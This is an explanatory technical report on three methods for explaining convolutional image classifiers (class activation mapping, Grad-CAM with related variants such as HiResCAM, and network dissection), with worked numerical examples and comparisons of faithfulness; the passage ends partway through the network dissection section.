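# Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and network dissection: three ways to explain what a convolutional image classifier does

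## What a convolutional classifier computes and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network turns an image into numbers by sliding many small filters across it, layer after layer. A convolutional image classifier ends with one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "hen" or "kitchen", and its answer is the class with the highest number. Training on labelled photographs sets the filters' weights, which often number in the millions, and nobody decides in advance what any one filter is for. A network can therefore classify well even though its makers cannot tell which part of a photograph determined the answer, or what the filters respond to.

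This report covers three of the many methods researchers have proposed for explaining what a convolutional image classifier does. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which draws a heat map of the image regions that raised the score of one class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to networks that CAM could not handle. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead labeled individual filters with words such as "lamp".

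Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have since replaced convolutional networks in part of computer vision, but convolutional classifiers remain common in applied work. Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, counted 127 studies that classify photographs of the mouth. Convolutional networks appear in 115 of them and transformers in 25, and some studies combine the two. Only 47 of the studies offered any explanation of the classifier's output, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. Network dissection is not among the techniques the reviewers counted. Outside medicine, *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to both the correct and incorrect answers of a small network that sorts plant images into 38 classes. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues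 (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on CAM methods, several of them for transformers rather than convolutional networks.

### From pixels to activation maps

VGG-16, a network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, is simple enough to follow from end to end. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, gave it an input of 224×224 pixels, each with three colour values. The first convolutional layer holds 64 filters. Each filter covers a window of 3×3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. At every position in the image the network multiplies the 27 values in the window by the 27 weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total by zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the step as

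f = max(w·x, 0)

where x is the patch of input under the window and w is the filter's list of weights.

One such filter, applied at every position, is a *unit*, which many papers call a channel. The grid of values it produces for one image is its *activation map*. The values are high where the image matches the filter's pattern and zero where the match is poor or negative.

The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's 64 activation maps instead of to the pixels, so each of its units has 3×3×64 = 576 weights and responds to combinations of simpler patterns. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, with 4,224 units in all. *Pooling* follows five of these layers. It keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the grid in both directions. The grid shrinks from 224×224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells on a side, while the number of units per layer grows from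 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer comes just before the fifth pooling, so it produces 512 activation maps of 14×14 values each.

### From activation maps to class scores

VGG-16's fifth pooling layer outputs 7×7×512 = 25,088 numbers. These go to a *fully connected* layer, where each of 4,096 outputs has a separate weight for every number. That layer contains over 100 million of the network's 138 million weights. Two more fully connected layers follow, and the last produces 1,000 *class scores*, one per class. No single weight measures how much a given unit counts towards a given class, because the unit has separate weights for each position in the image and its influence then passes through two more layers.

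Lin and colleagues proposed a much simpler ending, *global average pooling* (GAP). It replaces each activation map by its average, one number per unit, and discards position altogether. A 3×3 map with a 9 in one corner and zeros elsewhere averages 1, and so does a map with a 1 in every cell. In their own network each class had one map, whose average went straight into the final step. Later designs put one linear layer after the averages, so that the score of a class is

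S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

where F₁ is the average of the first unit's map and w₁ the weight that links this unit to the class. With two units that average 2.0 and 1.0, and weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the score is 2.5. Here one weight does record what each unit contributes to each class, and CAM depends on that fact.

The last step, *softmax*, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the second score then drops to 1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.96, although its own score has not changed. A probability thus reflects both the evidence for one class and the lack of evidence for the others. CAM and Grad-CAM both work on the class score before softmax, which does not depend on the other classes' scores.

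Four network designs recur in the research on these methods:

- AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in image recognition. It has five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected ones.
- VGG-16 is deeper, uses only 3×3 filters, and also ends in fully connected layers.
- GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, describe, has 22 layers and applies filters of several sizes side by side. It ends in GAP and one linear layer.
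- ResNet, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, adds the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. It too ends in GAP and one linear layer.

*Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer convolutional networks, and in all three the image classifier was still GAP followed by a linear layer.

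Most of the training uses two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places. The challenge version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Places consists of scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts; Bau and colleagues used one subset with 2.4 million images in 205 categories and another with 1.6 million in 365. Researchers can train the same network design on either collection, so they use names such as ImageNet-AlexNet and Places-AlexNet. The choice of collection matters for network dissection because a scene classifier receives no labels for the objects in a room, so any unit that responds to lamps developed that response without a lamp label.

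### Why heat maps are coarse

CAM and Grad-CAM usually take their values from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues choose this layer because late layers respond to parts of objects instead of edges and still keep their values in a spatial grid, which fully connected layers do not. But the grid is coarse, at 7×7 in GoogLeNet and ResNet and 14×14 in VGG-16. For AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues report 13×13 and Selvaraju and colleagues report 14×14. On a 224-pixel image, neighbouring cells of a 7×7 grid are 32 pixels apart.

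Software enlarges such a grid to lay it over the photograph. Grad-CAM uses bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel of the enlarged map a weighted average of the nearest grid values, with closer ones counting for more. Halfway between neighbouring cells with values of 2 and 6, for example, the enlarged map has a value of 4. Enlargement spreads the 49 numbers of a 7×7 map over 50,176 pixels without adding information, so the smooth contours in published heat maps come from the interpolation and cannot trace the edge of an object. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists low resolution among the pitfalls of CAM on tissue images, where the map may miss small structures. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues found that networks located objects better when the grid was finer, so they removed several late layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14×14 grid.

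A second, easily overlooked kind of blur arises because each value in an activation map depends on a window of the image. Simonyan and Zisserman note that this window is 5×5 pixels for two stacked 3×3 layers and 7×7 for three. By the same count, including the pooling layers, a single value in VGG-16's last activation maps can depend on a window of 196×196 pixels, about three quarters of the image. A bright cell in the upper left of the map therefore means that something in a wide window around that point activated the unit, and it may not be directly under the bright cell.

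### Gradients and overlap

Grad-CAM uses gradients. The *gradient* of a class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and everything else at the same stage stays fixed. Suppose a unit has the value 3.0 at one grid cell and the score for "hen" is 12.0. If raising the value to 3.1 raises the score to 12.2, the gradient is about 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. A negative gradient means that the score would fall if the value rose. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all units and cells. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but Grad-CAM leaves the weights unchanged and uses only the gradients with respect to the activation maps. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which need not equal contribution. Where a score has levelled off, a small change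 in a feature barely affects it, even if removing the feature entirely would lower it.

Both families of methods also need a way to compare a region marked by a computer with one marked by a person. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a person outlines a dog that covers 100 cells, and the strongest values of a heat map cover 80 cells, 60 of them on the dog. The two regions together cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 cells, so the IoU is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. If the heat map instead marks only the dog's head, which covers 20 cells, the IoU drops to 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, even though every marked cell is on the dog. In examples from Zhou and colleagues, the maps for "briard" (a breed of dog) and "hen" do highlight the animal's head. If the head raised the score, the map with the low IoU is the correct one.

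### Two different questions

A researcher who uses CAM or Grad-CAM picks one image and one class to find where in the image the evidence for that class lay. The result is a set of positions that changes with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" marked the round upper part, while the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. Neither map identifies what the network detected there, which might have been the shape, the stone or the windows.

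Network dissection runs a large collection of labelled images through the network to learn what one unit responds to in general, and summarizes the result in a word, such as "lamp". The calculation doesn't use class scores, and the word stays the same whichever photograph the network classifies next. The word therefore doesn't show whether the unit was active on a particular picture of a living room or, if it was, how much weight it had in the score for "living room".

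### Faithful explanations and sensible-looking ones

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the network computed. It is *plausible* if people find it sensible, for instance because the heat map covers the object they would have pointed to. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map would mark the water, and most viewers would call it a bad map. A method that outlined the most prominent object in every photograph would satisfy the same viewers but reveal nothing about the classifier. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, divides the numerical tests into those for localisation, such as IoU with a hand-drawn box, and those for faithfulness, which check how the network's output changes when parts of the image are removed or restored.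 Eshghi and colleagues make the same distinction and note that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful.

Recent applied papers do not always distinguish between a map that looks plausible and one that is faithful to the model. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, from 2026, presents Grad-CAM maps as a way to verify that the model relies on biologically relevant features, such as the shape of the nucleus, and not on the background. That inference holds only if the maps are faithful, and a plausible appearance is not evidence that they are. Jones Ortega and colleagues are more careful. They measured how well heat maps overlapped with tumour outlines drawn by experts, and stated that the result shows spatial correspondence, not faithfulness. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, also from 2026, reports that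 the maps can differ substantially between network designs trained for the same task, which is a practical reason for caution. According to *StoneXAI-Net*, the main problem in the kidney-stone imaging literature is that explanation is "demonstrated rather than assessed".

Network dissection measures the overlap, as intersection over union (IoU), between a unit's active regions and the objects that people outlined in the images, such as lamps. A high IoU shows that the unit's behaviour matches a human category, but it doesn't show that any class score depends on the unit. Testing that requires switching the unit off and seeing what changes.

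## How CAM and Grad-CAM compute a heat map

CAM and Grad-CAM both divide a class score among the positions of the last activation maps. In a network that ends in global average pooling (GAP) and one linear layer, the division is exact because it only rearranges the sum that produced the score. In other networks, Grad-CAM replaces CAM's weights with averaged gradients, so its map can differ from what the network computed and even mark evidence against a class as evidence for it.

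### The class score as a sum over positions

Let fₖ(i,j) be the value of unit k in row i and column j of the grid, and let Z be the number of cells, which is 25 for a 5×5 grid. In this notation, the average that GAP computes for unit k is

Fₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i,j)

Putting this average into the class score, S = Σₖ wₖFₖ, gives

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i,j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i,j)

The network works in the order on the left: it averages over positions, then adds up the units. The right-hand side has the same terms in the other order, units first and positions last. Zhou and colleagues define the class activation map as the inner sum, before anything adds up the positions:

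M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i,j)

The class score is therefore the average of M over all cells. Each cell's value shows how much that cell raised the score, or lowered it if the value is negative.

Zhou and colleagues describe Fₖ as an average but write it as a plain sum, so in their version the cells of M add up to the score instead of averaging to it. The two versions differ only by the factor Z, which is the same for every unit and every cell. They also set the *bias*, a constant that a linear layer normally adds to each class score, to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. In a network that keeps its bias, the map accounts for the score minus that constant, which is the same for every photograph and isn't tied to any position.

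### A living room on a 5×5 grid

Suppose a scene classifier has only three units, which respond to sofas, lamps and sky, and their weights for the class "living room" are 1, 0.8 and −0.5. On one photograph, the sofa unit has the values 4, 6 and 4 in columns 2 to 4 of row 4, and a 2 in row 5, column 3. The lamp unit has a 5 and a 3 in the top two cells of column 5. The sky unit responds to a window at the upper left, with a 2 in each of the first three cells of row 1 and a 1 in each of the first two cells of row 2. All other values are zero. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the three results gives the CAM:

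| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sofa cells add up to 16, the lamp cells to 6.4 and the sky cells to −4, for a total of 18.4. Dividing by the 25 cells gives a score of 0.736. The network computes the same score by averaging each map with GAP and then applying the weights. The three maps average 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32, and 1 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.736.

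The top right cell and the left end of the sofa both have the value 4. The first comes from a lamp activation of 5 and a weight of 0.8, and the second from a sofa activation of 4 and a weight of 1. They have the same colour in the heat map, which doesn't show which unit was responsible. In a real network, hundreds of units can be active at the same cell, and the map shows only their weighted sum. A value near zero may therefore mean that the units were barely active there, or that strong evidence for the class was cancelled out by equally strong evidence against it.

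The activation maps are the same for every class, and only the weights differ. If "beach" had the weights −0.5, −0.2 and 1, its map for the same photograph would be positive only in the five sky cells.

### What CAM requires of the network

The rearrangement works only if each unit has the same weight for a class at every position. VGG-16 and AlexNet do not meet this condition, because their fully connected layers weight every position separately. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the fully connected layers and the last pooling layer, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 units, and ended each network with GAP and a linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. Training from scratch gave similar results.

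The rebuilt networks classified less accurately. The table shows error rates in percent on ImageNet's validation images. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
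|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues report a usual accuracy loss of 1 to 2 percent. That matches the top-5 results for VGG and GoogLeNet, but the top-1 losses are larger, and AlexNet lost 8.5 points before they added two layers to it.

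GoogLeNet lost 3.1 points of accuracy for a different reason. The original network already ended in GAP, so CAM works on it unchanged, but Zhou and colleagues modified it to get a finer grid. ResNet and DenseNet don't need rebuilding either. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. CAM doesn't reduce the accuracy of any of these three networks if a coarse map is acceptable.

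Average pooling helps the network locate objects. *Global max pooling* keeps only the largest value of each activation map, so the other cells don't affect the score. Zhou and colleagues argue that training with max pooling therefore doesn't encourage a network to respond to more than the most distinctive part of an object, whereas with average pooling every low value reduces the unit's output. A GoogLeNet they trained with max pooling classified almost as well as the one with average pooling (35.6 against 35.0 percent top-1 error) but located objects less accurately.

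### Grad-CAM: averaged gradients instead of weights

A network with several fully connected layers has no weight wₖ to read off. Grad-CAM estimates a substitute for each photograph. The network first processes the image as usual, and the user picks a class. One backward pass then computes the gradient of the class score S with respect to every value in the chosen layer, and Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each unit's map:

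αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂fₖ(i,j)

The number αₖ takes the role of the weight. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation map by it, adds up the results and replaces negative totals by zero:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ fₖ(i,j) )

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(·, 0), which the network also applies to its filters' outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues write Aᵏ for the activation map called fₖ here. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 maps of 14×14 values, so the backward pass produces 100,352 gradients. Averaging them over each map gives 512 weights, and the weighted sum of the maps gives a heat map of 196 numbers.

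Selvaraju and colleagues call αₖ a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow the activation maps. For small changes around a given photograph, those layers behave almost like a linear function, and αₖ summarizes its slope for one unit. Unlike CAM's wₖ, which is fixed for the network, αₖ can vary between photographs, because the input determines which units in the later layers are active. The same unit can therefore raise the score for "hen" in one photograph and lower it in another.

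Grad-CAM doesn't change the network, so accuracy stays the same. Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-1 error of 30.38 percent for the VGG-16 they explained with Grad-CAM, and 33.40 percent for the rebuilt version that CAM needs. Grad-CAM also works for any output with a gradient, not only class scores. They applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked what colour a fire hydrant was. The map covered the red lower part for the answer "red" and the cap for "yellow".

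Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects progressively worse in earlier layers.

### Why the two methods agree when GAP comes last

Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM reproduces CAM wherever CAM applies. Because Fₖ is the average of Z values, raising one of them by a small amount raises Fₖ by 1/Z of that amount, so ∂Fₖ/∂fₖ(i,j) = 1/Z. Because S = Σₖ wₖFₖ, the gradient of the score with respect to Fₖ is wₖ. The chain rule multiplies the two:

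∂S/∂fₖ(i,j) = wₖ/Z

Neither i nor j appears on the right. All Z gradients of a unit are therefore equal, the average of equal numbers is that same number, and

αₖ = wₖ/Z

In the living room example, every gradient of the sofa unit is 1/25 = 0.04, every gradient of the lamp unit is 0.032 and every gradient of the sky unit is −0.02. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is the CAM divided by 25, with a peak of 0.24 instead of 6. Software usually divides a heat map by its own maximum before colouring it, which removes the factor of 25. This also makes it harmless that published formulas use different constants. For example, *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives the Grad-CAM weight as the sum of the gradients, not the average.

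Because of this scaling, a photograph with a living room score of 0.7 and another with a score of 20 both get a map that peaks at 1. The colours therefore show how the evidence was distributed within one image, but not how much of it there was.

The proof covers only the maps that GAP averages directly. If the network applies a nonlinear function g to each value before the averaging, the gradient becomes wₖ·g′(fₖ(i,j))/Z, which varies from cell to cell, and CAM and Grad-CAM can produce different heat maps. So even in a network that ends in GAP, the agreement holds only for the last maps before the pooling.

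Selvaraju and colleagues report the same localization errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet, 60.09 percent top-1 and 49.34 percent top-5. Identical maps should give identical errors if they are turned into boxes the same way, but the two original papers describe different cut-offs for that step. The match therefore adds little to the algebraic argument that the maps are identical.

### What the ReLU removes

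In the living room example, the ReLU sets the five sky cells to zero. The map's cells now add up to 22.4 and average 0.896, compared with the score of 0.736. The difference of −0.16 is the evidence against "living room" that the ReLU removed. A Grad-CAM heat map therefore shows which regions supported the class, but a viewer cannot tell from it whether the evidence against the class was negligible or almost as strong as the support.

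Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they are interested only in features that raise the score, and they expect negative cells to belong to other categories in the image. To display what the ReLU hides, they reverse the sign of all gradients before averaging them. The resulting map, which they call a counterfactual explanation, marks the regions whose removal would make the network more confident. For the living room, it would consist of the five sky cells.

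The ReLU had a large effect on one test. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each heat map and counted an error if the class was wrong or the box did not match the one drawn by a person. The top-1 localization error was 59.65 percent with the ReLU and 74.98 without it. These numbers come from a separate set-up and don't match the 56.51 percent that the paper gives for VGG-16 in its main comparison, so only the differences within the set are meaningful:

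| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error, percent |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
| Largest gradient instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Backward pass of guided backpropagation | 59.14 |
| Backward pass of deconvolution | 83.95 |

Rescaling may account for part of the gap. The living room map's values run from −1 to 6, so if software rescales them to run from 0 to 1, an empty cell rises from 0 to 1/7, or about 0.14. With stronger negative values, empty cells would pass the cut-off and enlarge the box. The ReLU prevents this regardless of what the negative cells mean.

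The version with absolute values located objects slightly better than the standard method, although it cannot be a faithful account of the network, because it counts a unit that lowered the class score as if it had raised it. A good result on this test therefore does not show that a map is faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that this version's maps looked worse and pointed out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalizes a map that confuses two classes.

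### Where averaging goes wrong

When GAP comes last, averaging a unit's gradients loses no information because they are equal at every cell. In other networks they can differ. For example, a network might have a single unit with two cells, whose activations are a₁ and a₂, and compute the score as a₁ − a₂. If a photograph produces activations of 3 and 1, the score is 2. The gradient is 1 at the first cell and −1 at the second, so their average is 0. Grad-CAM then multiplies both activations by 0 and produces a blank map, even though the score depends entirely on these two cells.

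A blank map looks wrong, but a small change to the example produces an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the score is 3a₁ − a₂, which is 8 for the same activations. The gradients are 3 and −1, their average is 1, and Grad-CAM gives the two cells the values 3 and 1. The map therefore shows the second cell as weaker evidence for the class, although that cell lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this problem to the averaging. Because Grad-CAM multiplies a whole activation map by one number, a unit's contribution to the heat map always has the same pattern as its activation map, or the same pattern with all signs reversed. If the later layers treat the left side of the image differently from the right, the heat map cannot show it. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the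 averaging and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell:

H(i,j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂fₖ(i,j) · fₖ(i,j)

When a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the score a₁ − a₂ has the terms 1 × 3 = 3 and −1 × 1 = −1, which add up to 2. The score 3a₁ − a₂ has the terms 9 and −1, which add up to 8.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove a guarantee for networks in which exactly one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a network computes

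S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i,j) fₖ(i,j) + b

with a separate weight for each unit at each position and a bias b. The gradient with respect to fₖ(i,j) is simply wₖ(i,j). Each cell of the HiResCAM map therefore contains the terms that this position contributed to the score, and the cells add up to S − b. If a user applies HiResCAM to the last convolutional layer of such a network, it highlights exactly the positions that raised the score.

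GAP followed by a linear layer is a special case, with weights that do not vary by position. For ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map from the last layer, apart from a constant and the ReLU, and all three are exact there. HiResCAM's last-layer map differs from the other two only if the network has no GAP. For their experiments, Draelos and Carin had to alter a ResNet and a DenseNet so that they ended in one fully connected layer without averaging.

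The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, or to earlier layers of any network, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose two further layers compute the score from an activation a as 1 − ReLU(1 − a). At a = 3 the score is 1, and without the activation it would be 0, so the whole score depends on it. But the score is flat around a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the cell a value of 0. Grad-CAM has no proof of faithfulness for the networks where it was an advance over CAM. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that guarantees faithful, class-specific maps for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network for which the guarantee holds.

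Even the exact result applies to cells of the last activation maps, not to the pixels in the wide window that feeds into each cell. A later section describes networks that receive no information from part of the image, which can be used to test whether a heat map highlights areas that could not have affected the output.

Draelos and Carin ran their two altered networks on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with 20 kinds of object, and measured the distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions of the cells. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so the averaging changes real maps as well as constructed examples. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class because, for these networks, the true contributions are the HiResCAM map by definition. The averaging could also have misled a doctor reading a medical network's maps of chest scans.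 For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

In other cases the difference is too small to matter. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both methods to a network that classifies malicious programs converted into images. The maps were almost the same, so the study used only Grad-CAM afterward. According to the study, the differences should be larger at intermediate layers. The algebra supports this, since gradients there generally vary by position even in a network that ends in GAP.

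### Guided Grad-CAM and other ways to add detail

The Grad-CAM heat map is coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail from *guided backpropagation*. This older method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, discarding negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its output is sharp but nearly the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heat map to image size and multiplies it by this output, pixel by pixel. For "tiger cat", the combined picture shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears but not the dog beside it.

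The added detail is less trustworthy than the heat map. Draelos and Carin cite earlier work that found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that Guided Grad-CAM looks convincing even when the network's weights are random. The stripes may be visible because they are in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

### Later variants

Most later methods keep the weighted sum of activation maps but change the weights. The example with a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1 and the score a₁ − a₂ = 2 shows how much the weights matter. The table gives the maps before any final ReLU.

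| Method | How it weights the activations | Map | Sum of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0, 0 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more weight for cells with higher activations | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Ablation-CAM | Share of the score that disappears when the unit's output is zero | 3, 1 | 4 |
| LayerCAM | Gradient of each cell, with negative gradients set to zero | 3, 0 | 3 |
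| HiResCAM | Gradient of each cell | 3, −1 | 2 |

XGrad-CAM gets the total right but wrongly shows the second cell as raising the score. LayerCAM avoids this mistake by leaving out all negative evidence. Grad-CAM++, another method in this family, uses higher-order derivatives to give more weight to positive gradients, with the aim of covering several objects of the same class. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the shortcut Grad-CAM++ uses to compute these derivatives is valid only if the class score passes through an exponential function.

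Ablation-CAM doesn't use gradients, so it avoids the problem of scores that have levelled off. But with Feng and colleagues' formula, it differs from CAM even in a network with GAP. In the living room example, removing the sofa unit lowers the score by 0.64 and removing the lamp unit lowers it by 0.256, so their weights are 0.87 and 0.35. These weights already reflect how active each unit was, and the method multiplies them by the activations again. The brightest lamp cell reaches a third of the sofa's peak, compared with two thirds in the CAM.

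Score-CAM also avoids gradients. It masks the photograph with each activation map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. This takes one run of the network per unit, or 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measured it as roughly eight times slower than the gradient-based methods. Eigen-CAM displays the dominant pattern in the activations, using neither gradients nor class scores. As Eshghi and colleagues note, its heat map therefore doesn't depend on the class, so it can hardly explain why the network preferred one answer to another.

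*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rest of the method but explains the difference between two class scores, S_c − γS_d, where d is a class similar to c and γ sets the strength of the comparison. This helps with classes such as two similar bird species, which share most of their features, so a network with GAP has similar weights for both and their CAMs look almost alike. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a unit's new weight is its weight for c minus γ times its weight for d. Suppose the weights for sofa, lamp and sky are 1, 0.8 and −0.5 for "living room" and 0.5, 1 and −0.5 for "bedroom". With γ = 0.6, the paper's default, the weights for "living room rather than bedroom" are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.2. The sofa remains on the map, but the lamp almost vanishes because it supports both classes.

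Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by hiding the 5 percent of pixels that a map ranked highest. On a collection of 525 bird species, the network's confidence in the correct class, relative to the most similar class, fell by 0.192 with Finer-CAM and by 0.174 with Grad-CAM. They proposed this measure themselves, and it favors Finer-CAM because the method was designed to find the pixels that distinguish similar classes. On a standard measure that considers only the correct class, the two methods were nearly equal. Finer-CAM is best understood as a way to explain why a network assigns an image to one class rather than another, which a plain CAM is not suited to explain.

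In SVD-Fusion CAM, from November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues arrange the gradients for one image in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each unit. Grad-CAM replaces every value in a column with the column's average, while HiResCAM uses the table unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM takes an intermediate approach. It splits the table into patterns, each consisting of a spatial layout and a list of unit weights, and keeps only the strongest one to three. It also combines the last layer with a finer one, because small objects get lost in a coarse grid. They estimate that an object should fill at least four cells, or about 8 percent of the image on a 7×7 grid.

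Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used only the last layer to compare how strongly each method's heat concentrated on tumours in brain scans. On their scale, where an evenly coloured map scores 1, SVD-Fusion CAM scored 2.19, HiResCAM 2.02 and Grad-CAM 1.65. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the five strongest patterns in the gradients, which hold 63 to 69 percent of the gradients' total strength, measured as the sum of their squares. HiResCAM keeps the rest as well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that SVD-Fusion CAM's map is more concentrated but less faithful to the gradients.

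## How network dissection names units

Network dissection treats each unit as a detector that outlines one kind of thing in photographs, and names it after the concept whose labelled regions best match the areas where the unit is strongly active. The name depends on which concepts are labelled in the images, and on the activation cut-off and minimum overlap that Bau and colleagues chose.

### The labelled images

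Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It has over 60,000 images and six categories of concept:

| Category | Concepts | Images per concept, on average | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
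| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Computed from the pixels |

These counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, gives a total of 1,197. The totals probably differ because some words belong to two categories, such as object and part.

To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general words (for example "machine" for a car), and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can have several labels. If one source marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden lists it under "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels have no outlines and apply to the whole image.

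### From activation maps to a name

The network processes every Broden image once, and the software records each unit's activation map. It then sets a separate cut-off Tₖ for each unit k, so that only 0.5 percent of the unit's values exceed it:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

Here aₖ stands for the unit's values at all positions in all images. On a 13×13 grid, 60,000 images give about 10 million values per unit, of which about 50,000 exceed Tₖ. Because each unit has its own cut-off, a unit whose values are generally large has no advantage.

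Next, the software enlarges the activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, placing each grid value at the centre of the image window it depends on. All pixels with an enlarged value of at least Tₖ form the unit's mask Mₖ(x) for image x. The software compares this mask with the region L_c(x) that carries the label c, for every concept in Broden, and adds up the results over the images before dividing:

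IoU(k,c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

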